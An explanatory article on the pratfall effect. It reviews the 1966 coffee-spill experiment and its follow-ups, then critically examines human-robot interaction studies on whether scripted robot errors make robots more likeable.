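# The pratfall effect with robots: whether people like a robot more when it makes mistakes

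## The coffee-spill experiment of 1966 and how its idea came to be tested on robots

People may like a robot more when it makes mistakes. Nicole Mirnig and colleagues in Salzburg reported this in 2017 for a small humanoid robot. They attributed it to the pratfall effect, which social psychologists had first tested on people half a century earlier.

The pratfall effect, named after a comedian's tumble, is the claim that a blunder makes a highly able person more attractive to others and an average person less so. Attractiveness here means how much people are drawn to someone and has little to do with looks. The claim comes from a two-page paper, *The effect of a pratfall on increasing interpersonal attractiveness* (Aronson, Willerman and Floyd, 1966). It describes an experiment at the University of Minnesota in which students listened to a tape of a man who either did or did not spill his coffee.

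The three psychologists had predicted the result. They conjectured that someone who is good at everything may seem superhuman and therefore distant, and that a clumsy accident makes him seem more human. By that reasoning, an accident only makes an average man look clumsy, because he never seemed distant.

### Four tapes and 48 students

Forty-eight male students each heard a recording of an actor posing as a candidate trying out for College Bowl, an American quiz programme for university teams. The questions were hard.

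In the superior version, he answered 92% of the quiz questions correctly, and when the interviewer then asked about his school years, he admitted that he had excelled in class and outside it. In the average version, he answered 30% correctly and described ordinary grades and few other achievements. The experiment varied the quiz score and the life story together to represent ability, so the listeners could not respond to one without the other.

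Half of the tapes ended with a clatter and the candidate crying out, "Oh my goodness, I've spilled coffee all over my new suit!", as a popular account in MEL Magazine words it. The other half had no spill. Two levels of ability and two endings made four tapes, which works out to about a dozen men per tape. Afterwards the students gave their impressions of the candidate, and the researchers combined the answers into a single attraction score. Higher scores meant more attraction, and scores could be negative.

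| Candidate | Mean score with the spill | Mean score without the spill | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior (92% correct) | 30.2 | 20.8 | +9.4 |
| Average (30% correct) | −2.5 | 17.8 | −20.3 |

The more able man scored 9.4 points higher with the spill than without it, while the less able man scored 20.3 points lower. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one thing (the blunder) depends on the level of another (ability). Its size is the difference between these two changes, 9.4 − (−20.3), or 29.7 points. Without the spill, the man who knew nearly everything scored only 3 points more than the man who knew less than a third of it, but with the spill the gap was almost 33 points.

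### The famous half is the weak half

In the 1966 experiment, people liked the superior man more when he spilled his coffee. This is the finding the pratfall effect is best known for, but taken alone it was not statistically significant (t = 1.45, p < .18). Even if the spill made no difference to how people saw a superior man, samples this small would produce a gap at least that large up to 18 times in a hundred. Psychologists normally want that figure below 5.

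The t value also roughly indicates how imprecise the estimate was. It is the difference divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from sample to sample. A t of 1.45 on a gap of 9.4 points implies a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from a little below zero to more than twenty points.

The average man's loss of 20.3 points was significant. Aronson and colleagues had predicted the interaction, and it is hard to attribute to chance, since by the same measure it lies more than three standard errors from zero. But about two thirds of it comes from people thinking less of an average man after a clumsy accident.

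The blunder had no significant overall effect either. With groups of equal size, the average score across both candidates was about 13.9 from the men who heard a spill and 19.3 from those who heard none. These scores don't support the idea that blunders make people more likeable in general, and if anything they suggest the opposite.

The 1966 data therefore support "a blunder hurts an average person more than a superior one" much better than "a blunder helps a superior person". The gain for superior people may still be real, because an experiment with only a dozen listeners per tape can easily miss a true effect.

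Popular versions usually keep the second statement and drop the first. In a piece that appears in the Association for Psychological Science's *Members in the Media*, a manager chooses between two job candidates with equally strong records. One of them trips on the way out and spills his coffee on the new floor, and the pratfall effect supposedly predicts that he gets the job. This example also goes beyond the experiment because the 1966 score measured attraction to a person, not willingness to hire him.

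### What the follow-ups added

Several psychologists revisited the coffee-spill experiment in the following years. They found a number of conditions that change its result, and they separated the idea of attraction into parts.

Kiesler and Goldberg (1968) investigated what makes up an attraction score. They collected many kinds of ratings and ran a factor analysis, a method that finds groups of answers that rise and fall together. They extracted two factors: a socio-emotional one, close to what people ordinarily mean by "liking", and a task-related one, close to "respect". The communication researchers McCroskey and McCain later criticised the analysis because several questions belonged strongly to both factors and because Kiesler and Goldberg had not examined any other solution. They still accepted the main point, that attraction is more than one thing.

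Kiesler and Goldberg also told some participants that they were extremely similar to the man they were judging. The more similar participants believed they were to him, the more the blunder lowered their rating of him, and with enough similarity it did so regardless of his ability. This fits poorly with the simple explanation that a blunder makes a remote person more likable by making him seem more like everyone else.

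In *To err is humanizing—sometimes*, Helmreich, Aronson and LeFan (1970) looked at the self-esteem of the person doing the judging. People with high self-esteem preferred the able person who had not blundered. One explanation is that people measure themselves against others of similar ability (social comparison), so a confident observer who sees a competent equal blunder finds the resemblance uncomfortable and likes him less. People with low self-esteem also tended to prefer the highly able person, though nobody has established why. That leaves people with average self-esteem as the most likely to warm to a capable person who blunders.

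All of the original listeners were men, and Deaux (1972) found that the pratfall effect was stronger in men than in women. This seriously limits a finding that most people quote as true of everyone.

Mettee and Wilkins (1972) ran the most informative of these studies for thinking about robots, because they measured liking and respect separately. They also varied how bad the blunder was. In the minor version, listeners heard a cup spill and the man react with anguish. In the major version, they also heard the interviewer turn hostile and the man apologise profusely.

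After the minor spill, liking for the able man fell slightly but not significantly, and respect for him fell a little. After the major spill, liking for him rose significantly, while respect fell negligibly. Liking for the less able man fell after either spill, but more after the major one. Respect for him fell only after the minor one.

The minor version is the closer match to the 1966 tape, with its clatter and cry of dismay, and in that version the able man gained nothing. The major version differed in more than the size of the accident. Listeners heard a man being scolded and apologising for a spilled drink, so some of the extra liking may have been sympathy for him in the face of an unpleasant interviewer. The study does clearly show that the same event can affect liking and respect differently.

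Other researchers asked whether the type of blunder matters. A thesis at North Texas State University, *The Effects of a Social Blunder and a Task-Related Blunder* (1970), compared social and task-related blunders by superior and average people. Jones (1987), in *Competence and transcendence in interpersonal attraction*, similarly distinguished peripheral blunders, which are unrelated to the skill people are watching, from central ones, which involve that skill. Spilling coffee during a quiz is peripheral, while getting the answers wrong would be central. Jones proposed that peripheral blunders are the most likely to make people warm to someone.

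Jones then tested a different blunder, a slip with a computer, at three levels of quiz ability instead of the original two. The result was nearly the opposite of the 1966 pattern. Participants liked, respected and admired the incompetent and competent men more when they blundered, but the superior man did not benefit. Jones also tested the opposite of a blunder, a flash of unusual insight, and this too helped everyone except the superior man. Perhaps his scores were already too high to rise. Even so, the results do not fit a theory that predicts blunders will help superior people and hurt less able ones.

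### Nobody seems to have repeated it properly

Since the 2010s, psychologists have rerun many classic experiments with large samples and preregistration, in which they publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting data. This stops them from picking the analysis that best supports their hypothesis afterwards. No preregistered replication of the 1966 experiment appears to exist.

That isn't unusual for work of this age. The open-science organisation FORRT runs an atlas of replication attempts that covers more than 4,400 original findings, according to its *Has this study been replicated?* But FORRT's *Studies published in the 1960s* lists only 11 from that decade.

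The closest modern study to the 1966 experiment comes from Japan, though it still differs considerably. In *Does incidental pride increase competency evaluation of others who appear careless?*, Saito, Motoki and colleagues (2019) had 79 university students read about three smart people. One carelessly spilled coffee over the floor (the small blunder), one carelessly spilled it over himself (the big blunder), and one spilled it over himself because somebody bumped into him (no blunder). The students rated each of them from 1 to 7 for competence, warmth and attractiveness. Across these ratings, the small blunderer scored highest at 4.83, followed by the man who was bumped at 4.59 and the big blunderer at 4.37.

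That looks like a small pratfall effect for a small accident, but all three people were smart, so the study could not test whether a blunder affects how people see smart and average people differently. The man in the comparison condition had also spilled coffee. Every student rated the three in the same order, with the small blunderer first, so the order may have partly affected the ranking.

The team did preregister two larger online studies, with 108 and 290 participants, but these tested whether feeling proud changes how people judge others. The first found no such effect. In the second, the researchers failed to make people feel proud and stopped the analysis. Saito and colleagues make one suggestion relevant to robots, which is that the reaction to an accident may matter as much as the accident itself. Listeners in the older experiments heard the man's distress, whereas the Japanese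 participants only read about a coffee spill.

The idea that robot researchers borrowed rests on a small experiment with only men. It gave solid evidence that a blunder affects liking differently for highly competent and mediocre people, but not that a blunder makes the competent person more likeable. Follow-up studies disagree about who benefits. The idea is a reasonable source of hypotheses about robots, but researchers can't assume it applies to them.

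### From people to products to robots

Researchers in marketing applied a related idea, the blemishing effect, to products before the pratfall effect was tested on robots. Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala (2012) offered students a chocolate bar with several good points (chilled, a taste-test favourite, on discount) and let some of them see that the bar was broken. Distracted students who were about to sit an exam were twice as likely to buy the bar when they learned of the flaw, while students strolling about with time to think were half as likely. A flaw can therefore make a thing more appealing without making it seem more human, but it can also make it less appealing.

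By the 1966 explanation, a robot that never errs might seem cold and remote, like the quiz candidate who knows everything, and a mistake might make it seem less so. *Understandable Robots* (2022), which compares polite and impolite robots that sometimes make mistakes, cites the experiment for the idea that errors by a "superior person with intellect" make an interaction likeable, and then turns to errors by robots. It does not mention the average candidate, whose rating fell by twenty points after the spill. This leaves open whether a robot is more like the superior candidate or the average one.

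### How researchers make a robot fail

To test how a mistake affects people's opinion of a robot, researchers need the robot to make the same mistake at the same moment in front of every participant. Real robots fail often but unpredictably, so researchers almost always script the errors. They write an interaction in which, for example, the robot asks some questions and then gives instructions for a small building task. In one version the robot makes no mistakes, while in the other it repeats a word six times, starts talking while the person is still answering, or lets go of a block too early.

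Often, a hidden operator in the next room controls the robot, watching through a camera and triggering each prepared line or movement, while the participant believes the robot is acting on its own. This is called the Wizard of Oz method, after the wizard in the story who turns out to be a man behind a curtain. Researchers who use it don't have to depend on speech recognition, which might misunderstand one participant and not the next, and they can give both groups the same robot except for the planned errors. The Minnesota tapes provided similar consistency in 1966, since everyone who listened to a given tape heard the same clatter.

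The operator controlling the robot can be slow or press the wrong button, and then a participant in the flawless group sees a mistake too. Researchers also design the errors in advance, which tends to make them short, clear and harmless. A participant who has watched a robot stammer for a few seconds in a laboratory has learned little about living with one that puts the wrong pills in a pillbox.

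Some researchers show videos instead of a live robot, which are easier to keep identical. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), participants placed a bet on the robot, watched a video of it, and then placed another bet. The difference between the two bets showed how much the video had changed their view of the robot's reliability. Betting commits people to a prediction, which makes it a useful alternative to asking for their opinion.

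In the most common design, called between-groups, one group meets the faulty robot, another meets the flawless one, and the researchers compare the average ratings. Because each participant meets only one robot, nobody can work out that the study is about errors by comparing the two. But some people like robots more than others to begin with, so when the groups are small, a chance difference between them can look like an effect of the errors. Participants who meet only the faulty robot also don't know how the flawless one behaves, so they judge the robot they met against their own expectations of robots.

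The alternative is to have each person meet both versions. This keeps differences between people from affecting the comparison, but it also lets people compare the versions directly, and the order in which they meet them can affect the results, as it may have done with the three coffee spillers in Japan. The questionnaire in *Understandable Robots* includes the question "Did you feel a difference between the scenarios?", which only makes sense for people who have been through more than one.

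Researchers can also vary two things at once, as the 1966 experiment did. The 2025 paper *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (human–robot interaction) crosses a robot's competence with its attentiveness. The competent robot finds the cubes the task calls for, and it either follows the participant around or waits in place. A study with only a faulty group and a flawless group is simpler and corresponds to a single row of the 1966 table.

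### Slips, interruptions and dropped blocks

Robots can make very different kinds of mistakes, and researchers classify them in several ways. Three terms are useful throughout the debate about likeability.

A social norm violation is an error that breaks the expected course of an interaction, such as when the robot interrupts, repeats a question it has just asked, or stays silent when a person would have answered. A technical failure is an error that people see as a malfunction, such as when the robot keeps repeating a word or misses an object it tries to grasp. A task-related error damages the work that the person and the robot are trying to do. The categories overlap. A robot that fumbles a block has made a technical failure, which is also a task-related error if the block was the last one needed for a tower they were building.

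Errors can also be divided into slips, lapses and mistakes, categories that come from the psychology of human error. In a slip, someone has the right plan but carries it out wrongly, for example by knocking over a cup while reaching for it. In a lapse, someone forgets a step. In a mistake, in the narrow sense, someone correctly carries out the wrong plan. The betting study used these categories, and the type of error seemed to matter. On average, participants' scores for the robot's reliability fell by 3.40 points after a slip and 2.46 after a lapse, but barely changed (+0.19) after one of the study's two mistakes, which involved a thermos.

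The participants' comments fit this. Nearly half of those who saw the slip (14 of 30) gave the failure as a reason to bet against the robot, and so did 12 of the 28 who saw the lapse. Only 5 of 26 did so after the thermos mistake, and 3 of 30 after the other mistake, which involved a stapler. Some people may not think a robot has failed when it smoothly does the wrong thing. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* rightly calls the overall evidence for a difference between the failure types weak (p = 0.034 across five conditions).

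*Cognitive Trust in HRI* cites earlier work that compared robots' cognitive errors, such as forgetting a person's preferences, with physical ones, such as imprecise navigation. The cognitive errors harmed people's view of the robot more. The coffee spill was a physical error and had no bearing on the quiz.

Error recovery, meaning an apology, an explanation or another attempt after an error, can make all of these comparisons harder to interpret. If only the faulty robot apologises, the two groups differ in both the error and the apology, and a gain in liking could come from either. The 1966 experiment has the same problem, because the quiz candidate cried out about his new suit after spilling the coffee.

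### The Godspeed questionnaire

After the interaction, participants fill in a questionnaire, very often the Godspeed questionnaire, which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues put together in 2009 to make results from different robots easier to compare. Each item is a pair of opposite words with five steps between them, and the participant marks where the robot falls. The items are grouped into five scales, and the score on each scale is the average of its items.

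| Scale | Sample items |
|---|---|
| Likeability | dislike – like; unfriendly – friendly; awful – nice |
| Perceived intelligence | incompetent – competent; ignorant – knowledgeable; foolish – sensible |
| Anthropomorphism | machinelike – humanlike; fake – natural |
| Animacy | dead – alive; apathetic – responsive |
| Perceived safety | anxious – relaxed; agitated – calm |

Anthropomorphism here means how humanlike people think the robot is. It matters for the pratfall explanation because, if an error makes people like the robot more by making it seem more human, scores for humanlikeness should rise along with liking. The perceived safety items differ slightly from the others because they are about the participants' own state.

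The questionnaire measures likeability and perceived intelligence separately, so a researcher can see whether one changes without the other. Its scores cannot be tied to particular events, because participants rate the robot once, at the end, after perhaps ten minutes in which it greeted them, asked questions, made two mistakes and said goodbye. A higher likeability score in the faulty group shows that these people liked the robot more, but not what they thought of the mistakes.

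### Liking the robot, rating its work and approving of what it did

Suppose a friend helps you move house. She packs quickly and carries more than anyone else, but on the last trip she drops your lamp down the stairs, swears, and bursts out laughing. You may well like her more at the end of the day than you did that morning. You would still think she was an excellent helper, and you would much rather she had not dropped the lamp.

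Those three judgements are separate, and a robot can get any combination of high and low scores on them. Likeability is how much people like the robot as a whole. A performance rating is how competent, reliable or intelligent they think it is. Approval of an act means they think a particular thing it did was right and that it should do it again. Your friend scored high on the first two and failed the third. A surly professional who breaks nothing would score high on performance and approval but low on likeability.

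A fair amount of evidence supports the distinction between liking and performance. McCroskey and McCain had 215 students rate a classmate on 30 statements and found social, physical and task dimensions of attraction. "I think he (she) could be a friend of mine" belonged to the social dimension, and "I couldn't get anything accomplished with him (her)" to the task dimension. "He (she) would be fun to work with" sounds like a statement about work, but it unexpectedly went with the social answers (a loading of .56) and hardly at all with the task answers (.15). A robot study that asks whether people would enjoy working with the robot again may therefore be measuring how much they like it.

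Similarly, according to *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, earlier researchers found that a more competent robot gained cognitive trust, which is based on belief in its abilities, but not affective trust, which is based on feeling.

Researchers are more likely to leave out approval of an act than any other judgement. The Godspeed scales have no item for it. The questionnaire in *Understandable Robots* has items on whether the interaction was enjoyable and whether people can trust the robot, but these concern the robot or the session as a whole. To learn what participants thought of the error, a researcher has to ask about it, or give them a way to correct it and see whether they do. The 1966 attraction score has the same limit, because listeners could like the superior man more after he spilled his coffee without approving of the spill.

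## The case that mistakes make a robot more likeable

Most people know robots only from films, where they tend to work perfectly whether they are good or evil. In Digital Trends' *Human prefer faulty robots to flawless ones*, Nicole Mirnig argued that films shape what people expect when they meet a robot, and that people revise those expectations after dealing with a real one. She assumed that a robot that makes mistakes "makes us feel closer and less inferior to technology".

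Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues (2017) set out the argument more fully in *To err is robot*. They say that people learn from everyday products, as they do from films, to expect technology to work, because a television with bad sound doesn't last long on the market. This expectation is harmless with a television, but people treat a robot that talks to them as a social partner. A mistake should therefore humanise the robot, just as Aronson and colleagues had expected a spill to humanise the brilliant quiz candidate.

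Roboticists in England had already reached a similar view. In the University of Lincoln's *Research reveals robot flaws are key to interacting with humans* (2015), the doctoral researcher Mriganka Biswas asks, "how can we interact with something that is more perfect than we are?" John Murray, who supervised the work, limited the claim to companion robots, telling the BBC that nobody wants a robot that makes mistakes in a factory.

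Biswas and Murray deliberately gave their robots human failings. ERWIN, a robot head with moving eyebrows and jaws, made mistakes when it recalled simple facts. Keepon, a small yellow robot, became extremely happy or sad. Almost everyone found these versions more meaningful to interact with than the versions without failings, according to a University of Lincoln announcement that gives no figures. But extreme emotion isn't a mistake, so the Keepon result may only mean that people enjoy an expressive robot.

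In *The Effects of Cognitive Biases and Imperfectness in Long-term Robot-Human Interactions*, Biswas and Murray extended the work to three robots and five "cognitive biases", including forgetfulness, overconfidence and a habit of blaming others for failure. In the experiment with ERWIN, each person met the robot three times, at least a week apart. At the first meeting, the robot asked about things like hobbies and favourite colours. It mixed up the person's answers at one of the next two meetings and remembered them correctly at the other, in an order that varied between people.

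Across the experiments, participants preferred the biased robots. Because the meetings were spread over several weeks, the surprise of a first encounter is less likely to explain this preference. But overconfidence and blaming others are closer to character traits than to errors, so participants may have preferred a robot with some personality.

### Eight errors in about twelve minutes

The Salzburg team wanted to test errors that robots make in practice, and had spent years studying recordings of them. One of their collections had 201 videos with 578 error situations, according to *Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots*, a workshop report. The team used this material to divide errors into social norm violations and technical failures, and drew from it seven of the eight errors they scripted for the 2017 experiment.

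They used a NAO, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall that is among the most common in research. More than 13,000 are in use in over 70 countries, according to *10 Years of Human-NAO Interaction Research* (Amirova, Rakhymbayeva and colleagues, 2021). The robot stood on a desk about a metre and a half from the participant. Two researchers sat behind a bookshelf, one controlling the robot and the other running the cameras.

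Forty-five people took part, 25 men and 20 women. They were mostly university students with little or no experience of robots, and their average age was 26. Twenty-four met a robot that made no errors, and 21 met one that made eight.

The robot first asked each person ten interview questions, which took a little over three and a half minutes on average, and then gave them ten LEGO building tasks, which took a little over eight. The first three questions and first two tasks had no errors for anyone, so that people could get used to the robot. The rest came in random order, and in the error group the robot made errors in four of the questions and four of the tasks.

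| Part | Question or task | What the faulty robot did | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Would you like a robot to help with household chores? | Stayed silent for 15 seconds before it spoke again | Social norm violation |
| Interview | Why are some people afraid of robots? | Started talking after 2.5 seconds, cutting the person off | Social norm violation |
| Interview | Have you interacted with a robot before? | Broke off in the middle of the word "interacted" | Technical failure |
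| Interview | Is hardware or software more important to you? | Repeated the sentence six times | Technical failure |
| LEGO | Sort the blocks into two groups | Told the person to throw three blocks on the floor instead | Social norm violation |
| LEGO | Line the blocks up by size | Stayed silent for 15 seconds before it spoke again | Social norm violation |
| LEGO | Build something from the yellow and the blue block | Got stuck on the word "yellow" | Technical failure |
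| LEGO | Show your mood as a LEGO face and hand it over | Closed its hands repeatedly without grasping the board | Technical failure |

The flawless robot was a little odd too. It asked everyone to stack the single-coloured blocks, said the colours were not as it had imagined, and told them to take the stack apart. The comparison was therefore between two slightly whimsical robots, one of which also malfunctioned.

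One of the robot's errors, telling people to throw LEGO blocks on the floor, changed what they did as well as what they saw. Of the 19 people in the error group whose sessions were on video, 17 threw the blocks and the other two bent down and placed them on the floor. People in the other group sorted blocks at this point. Throwing LEGO is probably more fun than sorting it, and some of the extra liking may have come from that.

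### One prediction out of three came true

Mirnig and colleagues predicted that people would find the faulty robot more likeable, more humanlike and less intelligent than the flawless one. After the session, participants rated the robot from 1 to 5 on the Godspeed scales for these three traits.

| Scale | With errors (21 people) | Without errors (24 people) | p | Effect size r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
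| Likeability | 4.30 | 3.93 | .044 | .30 |
| Anthropomorphism | 1.97 | 2.33 | .109 | .24 |
| Perceived intelligence | 3.33 | 3.23 | .723 | .05 |

As predicted, people liked the faulty robot more. They rated it 0.37 points higher, which is conventionally considered a medium effect (r = .30), although the difference was only just statistically significant. People also liked the flawless robot, which scored 3.93, well above the middle of the scale, so the errors seem to have slightly increased the appeal of a robot people already liked.

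The prediction about humanlikeness failed. On average, people rated the faulty robot 0.36 points less humanlike than the flawless one. This gap was almost as large as the one in likeability, though it could well be due to chance. The result is a problem for the argument, which depends on humanlikeness rising along with liking. Mirnig and colleagues suggest that the robot's gestures may have hidden an effect. In both groups it moved its arms more or less at random to look lifelike, and nobody found it very humanlike.

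The prediction about intelligence also failed, but this helps the case for errors. A robot that stammered, interrupted and fumbled over twelve minutes seemed no less intelligent than one that didn't. The team's explanation is that the robot and the person were not working on a task together, so a failed grasp had little consequence for either of them.

The extra liking was for this particular robot. Participants also filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to robots in general before and after the session. Their answers did not change significantly, and the two groups did not differ significantly afterwards.

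Men and women gave similar ratings overall. The team compared all the men with all the women and did not look at the effect of errors within each sex, so the errors may still have affected men and women differently, as Deaux's 1972 result on human blunders would suggest.

### What the participants said

The argument depends on people expecting robots to be flawless, which the team could check using answers to the robot's opening questions. When the robot asked for three properties of robots, 24 people gave technical terms such as "mechanical" or "programmed", and 11 gave practical ones such as "helpful". Three mentioned precision or reliability, and one said that robots often make errors.

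Mirnig and colleagues conclude that people assume robots work without error. The interview answers are weak evidence for this, since describing a robot as "electronic" doesn't indicate how often someone expects it to fail. Later in the interview, eight people said they would want a robot to work reliably or make no mistakes, but this doesn't show that they expected it to.

At the end, a researcher asked the error group what they had thought when the robot made a mistake. Ten people were positive and seven were negative.

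The positive answers don't all support the same idea. Some people called the mistakes funny or friendly. One said the mistakes didn't make them like the robot any less, which is tolerance rather than extra liking. Another said it would be scary if everything went smoothly, because that would be too humanlike. For this person, the errors helped by keeping the robot machinelike, whereas the argument is that errors help by making a robot seem more human.

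Among the negative answers, people called the mistakes unpleasant or confusing. One person had thought the mistake was their own. Another said errors were to be expected from technology, so at least one participant had not come in expecting perfection.

The researcher had already asked people what they would change about the interaction, without mentioning errors. Seven said they would fix the robot's faults, such as the speech loops and the lack of time to answer. These seven disapproved of things the robot had done, although their group liked the robot more on average. The rest may have disapproved too, but nobody asked them whether the robot should do the same again.

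### What the cameras recorded

Mirnig and colleagues also counted how people in the error group reacted to the errors. Recording problems left them with videos of 19 of the 21 people, or 152 error situations at eight errors per person.

In 11 of these situations, what the robot did not come across as an error. Ten were long silences in which people were still busy with their bricks or just waited, and in the other, the participant finished a short answer before the robot could interrupt. In another 19, the person showed no reaction towards the robot. In each of the remaining 122, the person reacted between one and five times.

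| Reaction | After social norm violations | After technical failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze shifts | 26 | 43 | 69 |
| Smiles and laughs | 29 | 30 | 59 |
| Speech | 13 | 16 | 29 |
| Body movements | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| Other facial expressions, such as frowns | 6 | 17 | 23 |
| Head movements | 5 | 12 | 17 |

Technical failures drew significantly more gaze shifts, body and head movements, and other facial expressions than social norm violations, but smiles and laughs were equally common after both. The failed grasp drew the most reactions, an average of 2.63 per person. People had to say "grasp!" to make the robot close its hands, and they patiently repeated the command about four times on average, and as many as seven.

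Participants smiled or laughed 59 times, about four times for every ten errors, which fits with the idea that they enjoyed the mistakes. But nobody counted smiles in the group with the flawless robot, and people may well smile at a small talking robot that asks them to draw an animal in LEGO, whether or not it makes mistakes. The LEGO faces that participants built to show their mood were mostly happy in both groups, with no apparent difference.

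People can also smile for other reasons. When the robot told people to throw blocks on the floor, Mirnig and colleagues interpreted the laughter and glances that followed as signs of slight discomfort.

### A robot that points the wrong way

Mirnig and colleagues cite earlier experiments as evidence for the same effect. Of these, the largest gain in liking came from a Bielefeld study, *To Err is Human(-like)* (Salem, Eyssel and colleagues, 2013), in which 62 people unpacked a box of kitchen items with help from a Honda humanoid robot. For about five minutes, the robot told them where to put nine items, such as a vase, a sieve and an eggcup.

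Everyone heard the same spoken instructions, which were enough to do the task. One group met a robot that spoke without moving. For a second group, the robot added 21 gestures that matched its words. For a third, 11 of the 21 gestures were wrong, so the robot might say "put it up there" while pointing down.

| Measure | Speech only | Matching gestures | Partly wrong gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeability (1–5) | 3.69 | 3.92 | 4.36 |
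| Humanlikeness (1–5) | 1.98 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| Would like to live with the robot (1–5) | 2.63 | 2.95 | 3.90 |
| Error rate in placing the items | 2.8% | 2.7% | 11.1% |

The robot with partly wrong gestures had the highest average ratings for likeability and humanlikeness, and people were also most eager to live with it. But they did worse at the task, misplacing 11% of their nine items, or about one item per person, compared with one for every four people when the gestures matched. They also rated their own competence lower, at 4.05 out of 5 compared with 4.67.

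The claim that errors make a robot likeable depends on comparing the robot that gestured wrongly with the one that made matching gestures, because they differed only in whether they pointed correctly. Those two robots did not differ significantly in likeability (4.36 against 3.92) or humanlikeness. Salem and colleagues found significant differences in both ratings only between the wrongly gesturing robot and the motionless one, and those two also differed in movement. The answers about living with the robot come closest to supporting the claim directly, as they differed by almost a full point between wrong and matching gestures (p = .05).

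Salem and colleagues measured humanlikeness with traits that psychologists associate with human nature, including "distractible", "impatient" and "nervous". A robot that points the wrong way might well seem distractible, which would raise its humanlikeness score even if nobody felt closer to it.

Several people who saw the wrong gestures told the experimenter afterwards that the robot was "cheeky" or was trying to fool them. Salem and colleagues therefore offer two explanations. People may have seen the gestures as imperfections, which made the robot seem less like a machine. Or the robot may have become unpredictable, and people made sense of its behaviour by assuming it had intentions.

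The second explanation fits a 2010 experiment that Mirnig and colleagues also cite. Short and colleagues had a robot cheat at rock-paper-scissors, and people engaged with it more than with one that played fair. They thought the robot was cheating deliberately when it changed its hand after the throw, but that it had malfunctioned when it only announced the wrong hand. A robot can therefore become more interesting because people think it is being devious, which is different from seeming humble and fallible.

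### Slips of the tongue on the first and second day

In *A Robot's Slip of the Tongue*, Gompei and Umemuro (2015) had 44 students in Tokyo talk with a NAO about hot pots and stews on two separate days, for two or three minutes each time. On one day the robot made four slips of the tongue, in which it added, dropped, replaced or swapped sounds. In one exchange it scrambled *atatakai*, the Japanese for "warm", and corrected itself. Half the students heard the slips on the first day and half on the second.

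The students then rated the robot on 25 pairs of adjectives, which Gompei and Umemuro grouped into six factors. One factor, familiarity, covered how approachable the robot seemed. Familiarity was higher when a robot that had spoken perfectly on the first day made slips on the second, but slips on the first day made no difference. The researchers concluded that a robot should speak correctly at first and might benefit from some slips once people are used to it.

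The evidence for this is weak (p < .10). The design is also a problem, because everyone who heard slips on the second day was also meeting the robot for the second time. The interaction that the researchers tested is arithmetically the same as the average change from the first day to the second across all 44 students, so it would appear if students simply felt more at ease on a second visit.

The students who heard the slips on the first day did not find the robot more familiar on the second, which supports the researchers' interpretation. But 22 students in each group is too few to tell these explanations apart.

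Gompei and Umemuro's clearest result was that the robot scored significantly lower for sincerity when it made slips than when it didn't (p < .01). Mirnig and colleagues describe this as an effect of errors early in an interaction, but Gompei and Umemuro found it for slips in general.

The sincerity factor included "considerate", "friendly" and "affable", and "friendly" is also on the Godspeed likeability scale. A separate factor that included "amiable" and "good" did not change significantly. The slips may have made the robot seem more approachable on the second day, but they had either no effect or a negative one on the measures closest to likeability.

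Gompei and Umemuro also looked at which people respond best to slips. They split the students into high and low groups on each of 12 attitudes to robots, and found signs of a benefit in two of the 24 groups. These were students who thought robots should not be very varied and students who thought people should operate them in fixed ways. The researchers suggest that a slip may pleasantly surprise people with rigid ideas about robots. This would fit the argument about expectations, but at their threshold of p < .10, chance alone would produce about two such findings in 24 attempts.

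### The presenter that could not pick up its pointer

The best support for the whole argument comes from a less well-known experiment in Kyoto. In *Do Error-Prone Robots Build a Smooth Relationship with People?*, Tanigo, Takahashi and colleagues (2016) had a NAO robot give a slide presentation about a new café with a bookshop to 47 students, one at a time. With 24 of the students, the robot made seven mistakes, which added nearly two minutes to the six-minute talk. The other 23 saw the talk without mistakes.

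The students who saw the mistakes rated the robot as more approachable (p < .01) and more humanlike (p < .05), but less competent (p < .05). The argument predicts the first two changes, which did not appear together in Salzburg. Each judgement came from a single question, so the measures are cruder than a full Godspeed scale.

The mistakes did not affect what people thought of the café, which scored 82.1 out of 100 after the faulty talk and 83.5 after the flawless one. The researchers suggest that the loss in competence and the gain in warmth may have cancelled each other out. Students may also have just liked the idea of a café with books, which would have left little room for the score to rise.

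Then the robot started a short second talk about the laboratory and dropped its pointer in front of everyone. It reached down, said it couldn't reach, looked at the student, and slowly opened and closed its hand. Students who had seen the earlier mistakes found the robot more approachable, but they were significantly less likely to pick the pointer up and hand it back (p < .05).

Tanigo and colleagues had expected an imperfect robot to make people more helpful. They suggest that seven mistakes may have been too many, so that students got used to the robot failing. The robot had also recovered from all seven without help, and the students may have treated the dropped pointer as another false alarm.

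### When the robot reacts to its own mistake

In several supporting studies, people seem to respond to what the robot does after an error as much as to the error itself. Yasuda and Matsumoto (2013), in *Psychological impact on human when a robot makes mistakes*, started from the observation that people grow fond of children despite their mistakes. They built a robot that sometimes made mistakes. When it behaved adequately afterwards, people had a more positive impression of it than of a perfect robot.

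In *Believing in BERT* (2016), 15 of 21 participants preferred an expressive robot that made more errors to a more efficient silent one, even though working with the expressive robot took 50% longer. The expressive robot appeared aware of its error and sorry for it, and most people seem to have forgiven it. Because the two robots differed in both errors and manner, the preference shows that a good manner can outweigh errors, but not that the errors helped.

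The same researchers worry about self-reports in general, because people may be reluctant to hurt a humanlike robot's feelings and may even lie to avoid it. If people are kinder on a questionnaire to a robot that has just made a mistake, some of the extra liking in these experiments could be politeness.

Kawai, Ayedoun and Tokumaru (2022), in *Human Impressions on Imperfect Robots in Cooperative Relationship*, had people play a simple volleyball game with a perfect robot and an imperfect one. The researchers linked the imperfect robot's mistakes to its emotional state, so that a player could attribute a missed ball to its mood. They report that the imperfect robot made a good impression despite its mistakes.

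In the experiments reported in *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (2025), people found a robot funnier and more relatable when it said something after its own error, and an expletive tended to work best. Not everyone liked the swearing, and one participant who disliked it said, "I am a swearer". These experiments compare ways of responding to an error, so they can't show whether people would have preferred a robot that made none.

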